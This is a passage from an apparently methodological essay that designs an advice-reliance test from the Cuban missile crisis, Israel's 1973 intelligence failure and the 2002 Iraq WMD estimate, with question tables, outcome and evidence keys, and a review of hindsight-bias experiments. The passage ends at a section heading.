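| The same question | 5 October | The above, plus reports that made San Cristobal a suspected missile site by about 1 October | Yes; settled | Contested, near even |
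| Will Soviet light bombers be in Cuba, assembled or in crates, on 31 October? | 19 September | Soviet bombers already supplied to other countries; risk of an American reaction | Yes; settled | For two people to key |
| Will there be a Soviet submarine base in Cuba on 31 October? | 19 September | Military advantage to Moscow; no sign of construction | No; settled | Probably not |
| Will more than 20,000 Soviet military personnel be in Cuba on 22 October? | 19 September | Passenger ships; an estimate of about 4,000 | Yes; settled by later Soviet accounts | Probably not |
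| Will nuclear warheads be in Cuba on 19 October? | 19 September | Nothing direct | Yes; settled by later Soviet accounts | Probably not |

The drafters mentioned both the bombers and the submarine base as possibilities, but only the bombers came. The CIA believed that 42 had arrived before the American naval blockade began. Its list of the other Soviet forces on the island in late November, after weeks of close photography, includes no submarine base.

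### Israel and the theory of when Egypt would fight

Israel's military intelligence branch, Aman, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and disable its airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept". In 1973 Egypt still lacked the aircraft it wanted, so Aman did not expect a major war soon.

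The Concept came from good sources. The best was Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and an aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan gave secret Egyptian documents to the Mossad. The Concept was probably a fair account of Egyptian policy until October 1972, when Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. Uri Bar-Joseph (2016), an Israeli historian, writes in *The Angel* that Marwan passed on news of this change too. Aman still kept the Concept, much as one analyst in the Ariane study repeated a report that later reports had made out of date.

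By the afternoon of 5 October 1973 a good deal of evidence pointed towards war, but most of it had another possible explanation.

| Evidence | Reassuring explanation at the time |
|---|---|
| King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, on 25 September that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Syria feared an Israeli attack, or wanted to retaliate for the loss of about a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September |
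| Photographs taken on 4 October showed an exceptional concentration of Egyptian troops and guns along the Suez Canal | Egypt was holding a large autumn exercise, as it had in earlier years |
| The Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria on the night of 4 October | Perhaps a quarrel with its allies; Aman had no firm explanation |

On 5 October Aman's analysts acknowledged that the Egyptian deployment looked offensive, but they judged an attack unlikely because they saw no sign that Sadat had changed his mind about the balance of forces. In Zlotnick's terms, they thought each piece of evidence was almost as likely without a coming war as with one. The weakness in this reasoning is that the third item was hard to explain without a coming war, and all three came within two weeks.

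Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote papers on 1 and 3 October saying that the exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not send them to headquarters, so they belong only in a file about what Southern Command knew.

Bar-Joseph argues that in the days before the war Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, did not have a set of secret listening devices inside Egypt fully switched on, but let his superiors believe they were working. Anyone who believed this would take the lack of alarming intercepts as a good sign. A file that mentions the devices must therefore make clear whether they were on, or participants will make the same mistake.

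### Marwan's warning and the hour of the attack

Marwan's warning came in stages, so the date "5 October" is not precise enough for this case. During the night of 4 October, he told the Mossad that he needed to see its director, Zvi Zamir, about a coming war. Zamir flew to London and met him late on the evening of the 5th. Marwan told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day towards evening, and the message reached Israel in the early hours of the 6th. Israeli leaders took this to mean about 6 p.m. and prepared for that time, but the attack began at about 2 p.m.

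A cut-off of 6 p.m. Israeli time on 5 October keeps the London meeting out of the file. The builder could add a second item with a cut-off of 5 a.m. on the 6th, include Zamir's message, and ask whether an attack will begin before 4 p.m. The outcome key for that item is "yes", although the best evidence in the file points to "no".

Even readers who had the message could reasonably disagree about whether war was coming, because Marwan had warned of one before. In April 1973 he and other sources reported that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, took the threat seriously and raised the army's readiness, while Zeira thought war unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose.

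Suppose an agent like Marwan warns of nine out of ten real attacks, and analysts at first expect him to raise a false alarm in one quiet period out of ten. His warning is then nine times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. If the odds were 4 to 1 against war beforehand, they become 9 to 4 in favour, or about 69 per cent. If his false alarm in the spring leads analysts to expect false alarms in three quiet periods out of ten, the new warning multiplies the odds by only three, and the chance of war is about 43 per cent. Whether the warning makes war more likely than not therefore depends on how much one false alarm should count against him.

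The spring alert also pairs naturally with the October item. Both files can include troop movements, a warning from a trusted agent and a reassuring official view, and the question for both can be whether Egypt will launch a major attack across the canal within 30 days. The official view was right in the spring and wrong in the autumn. An aid that always followed Marwan's warnings would therefore give good advice only in the autumn, and participants could not score well on the pair by always trusting either Marwan or Aman.

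The reason no war came in May is disputed. Sadat wrote in his memoir, *In Search of Identity* (1978), that he had not intended to fight then and had staged the alarm to mislead Israel. Bar-Joseph and others think he had a real plan and postponed it. Sadat's word alone does not settle the question, but the outcome key for the paired item depends only on the fact that Egypt did not attack.

### Two arguments that cannot supply a key

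Zeira later argued that Marwan had been a double agent whom Egypt used to deceive Israel. Ahron Bregman, a London historian who publicly identified Marwan in 2002, also came to regard him as a double agent, as he recounts in *The Spy Who Fell to Earth* (2016). They rely largely on the false alarm in the spring, the lateness of the October warning and the mistaken hour of attack. Bar-Joseph replies that Marwan handed over far more valuable secrets than any deception would have required, and that he probably didn't know of a late change to the hour. It would also have been strange for Egypt to arrange a warning that let Israel begin calling up its reserves on the morning of the 6th.

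In 2023, the Mossad published its own account, which defended Marwan as a genuine agent. Bar-Joseph's case seems stronger, but no reader of the file can check it, and Aman and the Mossad both have reputations to protect. If Marwan was a fraud, Aman's failure looks more forgivable and the Mossad loses its greatest success. Marwan died in a fall from his London balcony in 2007, and his loyalty is still disputed.

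The second argument is about blame. Israel's government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The commission published its first report in April 1974 and finished its work in January 1975. It concluded that the failure occurred because Aman had held on to the Concept, Zeira had promised the army more warning than he could deliver, and his analysts had not properly weighed the signs of war. It recommended removing Zeira and Elazar, but cleared Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility.

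Many Israelis thought this was too lenient on the politicians, and Meir resigned within days of the first report. Yigal Kipnis's *1973: The Road to War* (2013) puts more of the responsibility on Meir and Dayan, who had rejected Sadat's diplomatic approaches earlier that year. Most of the commission's papers stayed secret for decades. The Israel State Archives have since released testimony and government records, including a large online collection in 2023. These releases are useful mainly for dating documents.

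A US National Intelligence Estimate of May 1973 judged war unlikely in the following weeks. At the end of that month, the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that without diplomatic progress, fighting by the autumn would become a better than even bet. The US agencies' post-mortem, finished in December, concluded that their analysts had been wrong and had had enough information to give a warning. That conclusion does not imply that war was the more likely outcome, because a one-in-three chance of war would also have justified a warning.

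| Question | Cut-off date | Evidence available | Outcome key | Evidence key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Egypt launch a major attack across the canal within 30 days? | 1 May 1973 | Troop movements; Marwan's first warning; the Concept | No; settled | For two people to key |
| Will Egypt and Israel be at war before the end of the year? | 31 May 1973 | Stalled diplomacy; Sadat's threats; Israeli military superiority | Yes; settled | Contested |
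| Will Egypt launch a major attack across the canal within 30 days? | 5 October, 6 p.m. | Troops at the canal; Soviet evacuation; autumn exercise; the Concept | Yes; settled | Contested |
| If there is an attack on 6 October, will it begin before 4 p.m.? | 6 October, 5 a.m. | Marwan's second warning | Yes; settled | No |
| Was Marwan loyal to Israel? | None | Rival histories and agency accounts | Contested | Contested |

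### Which items to score

In the Cuba case, the two missile items and the items on the light bombers and the submarine base are suitable for the main score under the outcome key. The troop and warhead items also have firm answers, but the file gives participants almost no basis for judging advice about them, so a correct answer would mostly reflect luck or memory. The item on whether the estimate was reasonable should appear only in a separate report of contested items.

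From the Israeli case, the builder can score the items on the spring and October attacks and the item set on 31 May. The hour of the attack is better left out of the main score, because scoring it would penalize participants for believing the best source they had. Marwan's loyalty can go in the separate report, and the Agranat Commission's division of blame should not be scored at all.

No participant should see two files from the same sequence. Someone who has read about the false alarm of May 1973 will suspect that the October file was chosen because the next alarm was real, and the later Cuban file reveals what was still uncertain in the earlier one. The test's builder can disguise the names and places, give each participant one randomly chosen file from each sequence, and compare how different groups respond to the same kind of advice.

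## A worked case with rival inquiries: Iraq in 2002

The Cuban and Israeli cases were each mainly about whether one event would happen. The US National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002 on Iraq contained dozens of judgments about what a government already had or was doing. The agencies were right on some points, although people tend to remember the estimate as one big mistake about weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Agencies that disagreed with the majority also put their reasons in the text. A test builder therefore has to set the correct answer for each judgment separately.

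Senators on the Intelligence Committee asked for the estimate in September 2002, while Congress was debating military action. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report, the agencies had never before produced an NIE devoted to Iraq's WMD. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned Iraqi officials and scientists. The group's findings supply most of the outcome key. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to explain the failure, and its *Case Study* compares those findings with the estimate.

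### The estimate, item by item

Most agencies judged that Iraq was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program", by which they meant restoring its ability to enrich uranium. The WMD Commission describes their confidence in this judgement as moderate. In the estimate's own list of confidence levels, as reproduced in the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, the agencies have high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear programme, among others. They have moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.

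The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented. In the main text, it accepted that Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to acquire nuclear-related capabilities, but saw no compelling case for a comprehensive programme. In the summary for the president, its view was that the evidence showed "at most" a limited effort. A test builder who wants to use INR's dissent as advice has to choose between the two wordings.

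The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991 and had become less and less able to do so. It also found signs that Saddam Hussein was still interested in restarting the programme once sanctions ended. An item about what Iraq was doing therefore has a different answer from one about what Saddam wanted.

The nuclear judgment depended heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy since 2001. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought them poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre rockets. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons also doubted the use they knew best, and thought the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

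INR sided with the Energy Department, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors returned to Iraq that autumn, later did. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that the tubes were for rockets, although Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rocket while still trying to import better ones. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

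The agencies stated without qualification that "Baghdad has mobile facilities" for producing biological weapons agents, and the key judgments contain no dissent on this point. Virtually all the information came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The Iraq Survey Group found no such facilities. A test builder who wrote the answer key too early could have got this wrong, because in May 2003 the CIA and DIA concluded that two trailers found in Iraq were mobile biological weapons plants.

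Serious doubts about Curveball became known within the agencies after the estimate but before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations in February 2003. A cut-off date of 1 October 2002 keeps those doubts out of the file, but the builder should still label every report from Curveball as coming from the same source. The WMD Commission noticed that frequent items in the president's daily briefing gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from one source.

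The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical weapons. They thought it "probably" had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agent and possibly 500, but admitted that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. Again the key judgments contain no dissent. The Iraq Survey Group found no substantial stockpile and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production after 1991. Because American troops did find old chemical shells from before 1991, the item should test whether Iraq had at least 100 metric tons of agent, not whether it had "any" chemical weapons.

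The agencies were right that Iraq was deploying missiles that could fly farther than the United Nations limit of 150 kilometres. They also suggested that it had hidden up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles with much longer ranges, but the Iraq Survey Group found none. The single question "Did Iraq have banned missiles?" would therefore combine a correct judgment with a mistaken one.

Iraq was also developing a small unmanned aircraft, which most agencies thought was "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent". The Air Force's intelligence director objected that the aircraft's size strongly suggested reconnaissance. The WMD Commission counts the majority's judgment as wrong. But this item needs a second independent source before it enters the main score, because it concerns an intention and the commission relied on the Iraq Survey Group for the facts.

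Finally, the estimate included reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, a claim INR called "highly dubious". The agencies later withdrew the reporting about Niger because it came from forged documents. Yet the Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry, considered Britain's own intelligence on African uranium credible. Jervis (2017) writes in *The mother of all post-mortems* that the British apparently still believe it.

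| Question on 1 October 2002 | Estimate and stated confidence | Dissent | Outcome key and grade | Evidence key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Iraq have a nuclear weapon? | No; moderate | None | No; settled by physical evidence | No |
| Is Iraq restoring its ability to enrich uranium? | Yes; moderate | INR | No; settled by physical evidence | Contested |
| Are the aluminium tubes for centrifuges? | Yes; no separate level | Energy, INR | No; settled by convergent inquiries | Probably not |
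| Does Iraq have mobile biological plants? | Yes; high for biological weapons in general | None | No; settled by physical evidence | For two people to key |
| Does Iraq have at least 100 tons of chemical agent? | Probably; high for chemical weapons in general | None | No; settled by physical evidence | Contested |
| Can Iraq's new missiles exceed 150 km? | Yes; high | None | Yes; settled by physical evidence | Yes |
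| Is the unmanned aircraft for biological attack? | Probably; no separate level | Air Force | No, but on one investigation | For two people to key |
| Is Iraq seeking uranium in Africa? | Yes; no separate level | INR | Contested | Contested |

No agency was right about every item on the list. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, but it thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme because of other purchases and the reassembly of nuclear scientists. INR did best on nuclear questions but recorded no objection on chemical weapons. The builder can take both the right and the wrong advice on the tubes and the aircraft from the estimate itself, but has to write the right advice for the chemical item because no agency gave it.

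Several other judgments have no usable answer. The agencies expected Iraq to build a nuclear weapon within the decade "if left unchecked", but the invasion removed that condition. They gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme, so a participant has no answer to follow or reject. They also thought Saddam would probably use chemical or biological weapons once he had irretrievably lost control. He did lose control, but he had no such weapons, so scoring that judgment would count the mistake about stockpiles twice.

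### Earlier and later cut-off dates

In December 2000 the agencies judged that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group's findings indicate that they were right. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington research institute, thought that before 2002 the agencies were generally accurate about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but already overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. A test builder can therefore ask the same nuclear question with two cut-off dates, one when the official view was right and one when it was wrong.

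A third file could end in early March 2003. By then inspectors had been back in Iraq for months without finding any weapons programmes, and the IAEA had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Jervis finds it puzzling that neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered its estimates then. An aid that repeated the October judgments to participants reading this file would be giving them advice that was defensible in October but out of date by March.

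### The public version and the classified one

In October 2002, a week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA published an unclassified white paper based on the classified estimate. Mathews and Miller compared the two texts in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) and found that the words "we judge" or "we assess" had disappeared from five important findings. The classified text began one finding with "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of named chemical agents, but the white paper stated that Iraq had begun production.

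The white paper also replaced the agencies' dissents with phrases such as "most analysts believe". It omitted the list of confidence levels and the admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. The CIA added a phrase about possible biological attacks on the American homeland. Some cuts, however, made the threat look less serious, such as the removal of material on genetically engineered biological agents.

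Anyone rebuilding the case in late 2002 would have had only this version. It contained no sign that the Energy Department, as an institution, rejected the centrifuge theory, so they would probably have entered "yes" for the tubes in an evidence key.

In July 2003 the White House released parts of the classified estimate, including the dissents and confidence levels, and King (2003), a Republican congressman, had them printed in the Congressional Record. A fuller but heavily censored text followed in 2004. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, obtained less redacted versions in January 2015 and December 2018 and has highlighted the new material in the second. A builder should use the latest release, record which one it is, and check any transcription against a scan. The Australian copy lists about 550 metric tons of uranium stored at one Iraqi site, whereas an online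 copy of the CIA's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) lists 500.

Even the fullest release is mainly a finished estimate. Many of the reports behind it are still secret, and the public often knows them only through quotations in inquiries. The WMD Commission, for example, quotes a 1998 assessment in which some sources reported low-level nuclear research and others reported that all nuclear activity had stopped. Such quotations are useful, but the people who selected them knew the weapons did not exist, so a file built from them may contain too many doubts.

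The worked case should exclude the reports from one very well-placed source, because they were so sensitive that the analysts never saw them. Jervis's *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) recounts that these reports arrived while the agencies were writing the estimate, seemed to confirm it, and made senior officials more confident.

The two versions could also serve as advice scripts. One group of participants would read a wrong judgment with "we assess" and a note of the dissent, and another would read the same judgment as a flat statement. Any difference in over-reliance would come from the wording of the advice.

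### What the inquiries were asked

Five major reports dealt with the case, and they had different tasks.

| Inquiry | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004 | The US agencies' prewar assessments | The underlying reports did not support most of the estimate's main judgments |
| Butler Review, 2004 | British intelligence on WMD | Weak sources and missing caveats, but no deliberate distortion |
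| WMD Commission, 2005 | Why the US agencies were so wrong | Poor collection, untested assumptions and failure to check sources |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2008 | Whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence | Most statements about weapons did, but they left out doubts; claims of an Iraqi partnership with al-Qaeda did not |
| Chilcot Inquiry, 2016 | Britain's whole involvement in the Iraq war | Leaders presented the threat with unjustified certainty and went to war before peaceful options had run out |

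The five inquiries did not search Iraq again and relied largely on the Iraq Survey Group to establish what was true, so their agreement that there was no stockpile adds little to its finding. The same applies to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), which compares the prewar assessments with what investigators learned later. The inquiries are more useful for the evidence key, because the Senate committee and the WMD Commission each examined the original reporting.

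Butler and Chilcot are less suitable as sources for the answer key to an American estimate, since they examined what British officials knew. Butler's best-known criticism concerns a claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes. He held that the Joint Intelligence Committee should not have included the claim without explaining what it was believed to refer to. Chilcot's main conclusion concerns diplomacy, which participants are not asked to judge. But his report contains excellent material for scripts. Jervis recalls that British intelligence found credible a source who described glass spheres full of poison gas, while noting that the spheres closely resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

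Jervis also doubts that any of these inquiries could avoid hindsight bias. If Saddam had turned out to have active weapons programmes, he argues, few people would have cared that the agencies had been too certain or had left their assumptions unexamined. A builder can partly correct for this by asking the people who write evidence keys for successful estimates whether the same criticisms apply to those estimates.

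### The dispute over political pressure

The Senate committee's 2004 report and the WMD Commission both found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. In its covering letter, the WMD Commission told the president that the agencies had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong". The journalist Thomas Powers disagreed and argued about it with Jervis in The New York Review of Books in 2010.

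Jervis wrote that he began his research expecting to blame pressure, and would still have liked to. He changed his mind because, as far as he could tell, intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had reached similar conclusions, and because American analysts had formed most of theirs before the pressure grew. He also asked why, if analysts were giving the White House what it wanted, the CIA had refused to support the administration's claims about Saddam and terrorism. He accepted that there was some politicization later, when analysts saw that war was coming and did not try to obstruct it.

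Powers replied that the late stage was the one that counted. He denied that Russia, France, Canada and Germany had shared the American view, and pointed out that the Germans had warned the CIA about Curveball. He also thought the size and direction of the error needed no further explanation, since the evidence was thin and the estimate gave the White House the case for war it needed.

In Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Nexon objected to the argument about terrorism because officials may resist on a question where they think they can win and give way on another. His objection weakens Jervis's best evidence, though it doesn't show that analysts gave way on weapons. Powers's inference from the error is weaker still, because analysts who honestly overcorrected for missing Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 would have erred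 in the same direction.

None of this affects the outcome key. But if pressure inflated the estimate, the estimate's judgments are a poor guide to what the reports supported. That is another reason to write the evidence key from the file alone.

### Whether better analysis would have reached another answer

Jervis mainly argues that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have changed their minds. In his 2006 article, he complains that nobody tested alternative hypotheses and that analysts ignored negative evidence. But in his book *Why Intelligence Fails*, he considers the agencies' reading of Saddam "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives", as quoted in the Wall Street Journal review *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*. According to the review, he also doubts that hard questions from policymakers would have substantially changed the analysis. Israeli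 intelligence set up a team to argue the opposite case on Iraq, but the team did not persuade its colleagues.

The WMD Commission partly agrees. It does not fault analysts for starting from the hypothesis that Iraq had kept some weapons, given Saddam's record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors. It criticizes them for letting that hypothesis harden into a presumption, so that they began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The commission thinks they "could and should" have come much closer to the truth. A later review for the CIA adds that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998, when inspections ended.

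Powers goes further in his reply, describing the evidence as fragmentary and, in crucial places, flatly contradicted. His description suggests that a careful reader should not have reached the agencies' conclusion at all.

The economist Wolf defends the estimate in *Looking Backward and Forward*. Like Tetlock and Mellers, he points out that a probable claim can still be false, so failing to find weapons does not show that the estimate was wrong. He also suggests that Iraq might have destroyed or moved its weapons shortly before anyone looked. This was plausible early on, but the Iraq Survey Group's search and interviews make it very unlikely.

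Jervis's argument is weak on the tubes, because the Energy Department and INR reached the right answer at the time from much the same evidence. It is strongest on chemical weapons. INR was the most sceptical agency on nuclear matters and had no obvious reason to hold back on chemical ones, yet it recorded no dissent.

A yes-or-no question on chemical weapons cannot show the improvement Jervis has in mind. Suppose a participant first puts the chance that Iraq has a stockpile at 95 per cent, then lowers it to 70 per cent after learning from the aid how old the reports are. On a yes-or-no item she would answer "yes" both times, and the advice would seem to have had no effect. Percentage answers would show that the advice moved her a long way in the right direction.

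### Why an absence of weapons was hard to infer

In January 2006 the CIA finished *Misreading Intentions*, a secret study of how it had mistaken Iraqi behaviour for proof of hidden weapons. The National Security Archive found a reference to the study in a footnote of the Senate's 2006 report and requested a copy, which the CIA took almost six years to release.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from inspectors and admitted to parts of it only when they confronted it with evidence. It also destroyed weapons in secret, which left it unable to prove later that they were gone. In 1995 Hussein Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected, and Iraq began to disclose more because it feared what he would reveal. But by then, according to passages of the study published by Time, Iraq's habit of "cheat and retreat" had made inspectors and analysts unwilling to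 take new statements at face value.

The CIA's reviewers concluded that analysts had not spent enough time on the possibility that Iraq had changed. They wrote that by the end of 1995 Iraq's statements were "for the most part, accurate". The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes this from page 14 of their study, well behind the summary that most policymakers would have read. On page 16 the reviewers add that analysts had detected real deceptions but misread the reasons for them, which included protecting Iraq's reputation, security and status.

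In a Defense Media Network article, the intelligence scholar James Wirtz explains that obstructing inspectors was doing Saddam great political harm, and analysts could not believe that a rational leader would accept that harm with nothing to hide. The truth was also closely held. According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt work and destroy stocks.

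Under Bayes' rule, a fruitless search should do little to change the mind of someone who started from these beliefs. Suppose an analyst thinks the odds are 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, that Iraq has hidden weapons. Inspectors then find nothing, as would be certain if there were no weapons. If she believes Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would miss them eight times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 and the odds fall only to 7.2 to 1, or about 88 per cent. If she thinks inspectors would miss them three times in ten, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1, or about 73 per cent.

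Either answer could be reasonable, depending on what the file shows about Iraq's skill at hiding things. But on these assumptions a fruitless search can't make weapons *more* likely. Some analysts went wrong here. The WMD Commission found that they treated contradictory information as a sign of further concealment. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". Iraq would have given that explanation whether it was true or false, so the explanation should have left the odds roughly unchanged.

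A participant can therefore discount Iraq's denials without making a mistake, but counting them as evidence of weapons is an error. Participants who do either can reach the same answer, so a trial should ask for a sentence of reasons with each judgment. The builder should also leave out Saddam's own account of his motives, because no analyst had it in October 2002. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering how weak he was than about the consequences of keeping inspectors out, which would explain a good deal.

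## How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

People who know Saddam's explanation may find it hard to see why his evasions once looked like proof of hidden weapons. The builder can leave that explanation out of the case file, but a participant or grader may already know it. Psychologists have measured how much such knowledge shifts people's judgments and whether people can set it aside when asked.

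### The Gurkha experiment

Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments with students in Israel for his doctorate. In *Hindsight bias*, a section of a later book, he writes that Wohlstetter's study of the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. He published his results in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted the article as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

In the first experiment, students read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raids. The British suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after sharp defeats.

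One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true, with a different ending for each group. The British actually won, so three of these groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending based on the account.

| Ending | Average probability from students who read no ending | Average probability from students who read this ending |
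|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and of two patients in therapy. He repeated some of the tests with different groups of students, which gave him 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, reading an ending raised the average probability that students gave it, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. The largest rise was 23.4 points, for a British victory, so quoting that figure alone exaggerates the effect.

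On average, reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability, so a British victory would go from 33.8 per cent to about 50 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of the students who read an ending called it certain.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated each fact in the account for relevance on a seven-point scale. The officers' slowness to learn caution scored 4.28 among students who read no ending, 5.78 among those who read that the British had won, and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. A fact that a participant sensibly passed over can therefore look like one that nobody should have missed to a grader who knows the outcome, just as it can to a builder choosing documents.

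People who know an outcome can also bring in new facts to support it. In his 1974 report, Fischhoff describes a student who read that the Gurkhas had won and justified giving that outcome a high probability by saying that the United States had beaten the British in the War of 1812. Fischhoff notes that the war was not a clear British defeat.

Judging an outcome more probable after learning that it happened is not always a mistake. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has already seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win the fifth war, the judge may reasonably think such victories a little more likely than before. But this reasoning doesn't justify raising the probability when the task is to say what one would have thought without knowing the outcome.

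### Why telling people to ignore the outcome does not work

In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked eighty students to read all four accounts, each with an ending, and to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. In 13 of 16 comparisons they still gave the reported ending a higher average probability than students who had read no ending. The average rise was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment.

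The Gurkha account was an exception. Students trying to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8 per cent, almost the same as the 29.4 per cent from students who had read no ending. The average rise across its four endings was about one point, compared with nearly 12 points for the other three accounts. Fischhoff could find no explanation except chance. He may be right, but the Gurkha war is the account most like an intelligence case, and the evidence that people can't ignore an outcome comes mainly from the riot and the therapy patients.

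In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Knowing an ending raised their guesses about it by 8.7 points on average. Their task closely resembles writing an evidence key, where someone who knows about the Cuban missiles has to say what a careful reader would have concluded on 19 September 1962. The students who knew an ending also gave more reasons for their answers than students in the first experiment who did not know one, so a long list of reasons does not show that someone has escaped the bias.

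A participant who recognizes a case can't answer as if she didn't know the outcome, even if she honestly tries. Suppose that from the file alone she would put the chance of missiles in Cuba at 45 per cent and answer "no". She tries to ignore what she knows, but it still raises her estimate by 9 points, so she first answers "yes". The aid then wrongly advises "no", she keeps her answer, and the researcher records this as appropriate reliance. If she hadn't known the outcome, she would have agreed with the wrong advice from the start, and the researcher would have learned nothing from the item about how she responds to disagreement.

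In practice the shift could be larger or smaller than 9 points. Fischhoff's students had learned the ending of an obscure event a few minutes earlier, whereas people who know about Cuba may have read several books about it. In their review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs explain that people show more of the bias when they can tell a coherent story about why something happened. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias if people find an explanation that makes sense of it. Famous intelligence failures usually come with such an explanation. Anyone who has read about Israel's "Concept", for example, can readily explain why the analysts missed the attack in 1973.

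### Misremembered forecasts

Knowing the outcome also changes people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had 119 people estimate the chances of 15 possible events on each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same people to recall their estimates.

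After three to six months, 84 per cent of participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, they tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, though this effect was smaller. Both errors were worse after several months than after two weeks. Many events that participants had originally called very unlikely did take place, but hardly anyone remembered having rated them so low.

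Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, explained this research to intelligence analysts in a 1978 article that the CIA (1999) later republished. He thought hindsight would lead analysts to overrate their past judgments, and officials who read intelligence to underrate how much they had learned from it. He also expected overseers who investigate failures to think that analysts should have foreseen events that the evidence did not make foreseeable.

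Heuer's evidence about the officials came from experiments in which about 320 people answered factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias. Some of them later saw 25 new questions with the correct answers marked, and gave the answers they thought they would have given if the answers had not been marked. They overestimated what they would have known on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and on 20 in another.

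An analyst who gets good advice from an aid may likewise feel afterwards that she knew the answer all along. Asking participants at the end whether the aid helped would then make it look less useful than it was. This is another reason to record each participant's first judgment before showing the advice.

Heuer also tried to repeat the memory experiment with real analysts, but he had trouble finding suitable ones because CIA estimates rarely gave numerical probabilities for events whose outcomes were clear. He found only "several" analysts, who had worked on two very different subjects, and asked them to recall their estimates. He admitted that conditions were far from ideal and the results were not clear-cut, though he thought they tended to support the earlier findings. He gave no figures, so this is very weak evidence about analysts. He also suggested that foreign affairs professionals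 would be *more* biased than students because their careers depend on being right, but this is only a guess.

Research on other experts doesn't settle whether expertise reduces bias. Roese and Vohs report that an early review of many studies linked expertise with less bias, but a later one, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no link. They conclude that expertise doesn't always protect against bias. Researchers should therefore apply the same precautions to senior analysts as to everyone else.

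### How large and how reliable the effect is

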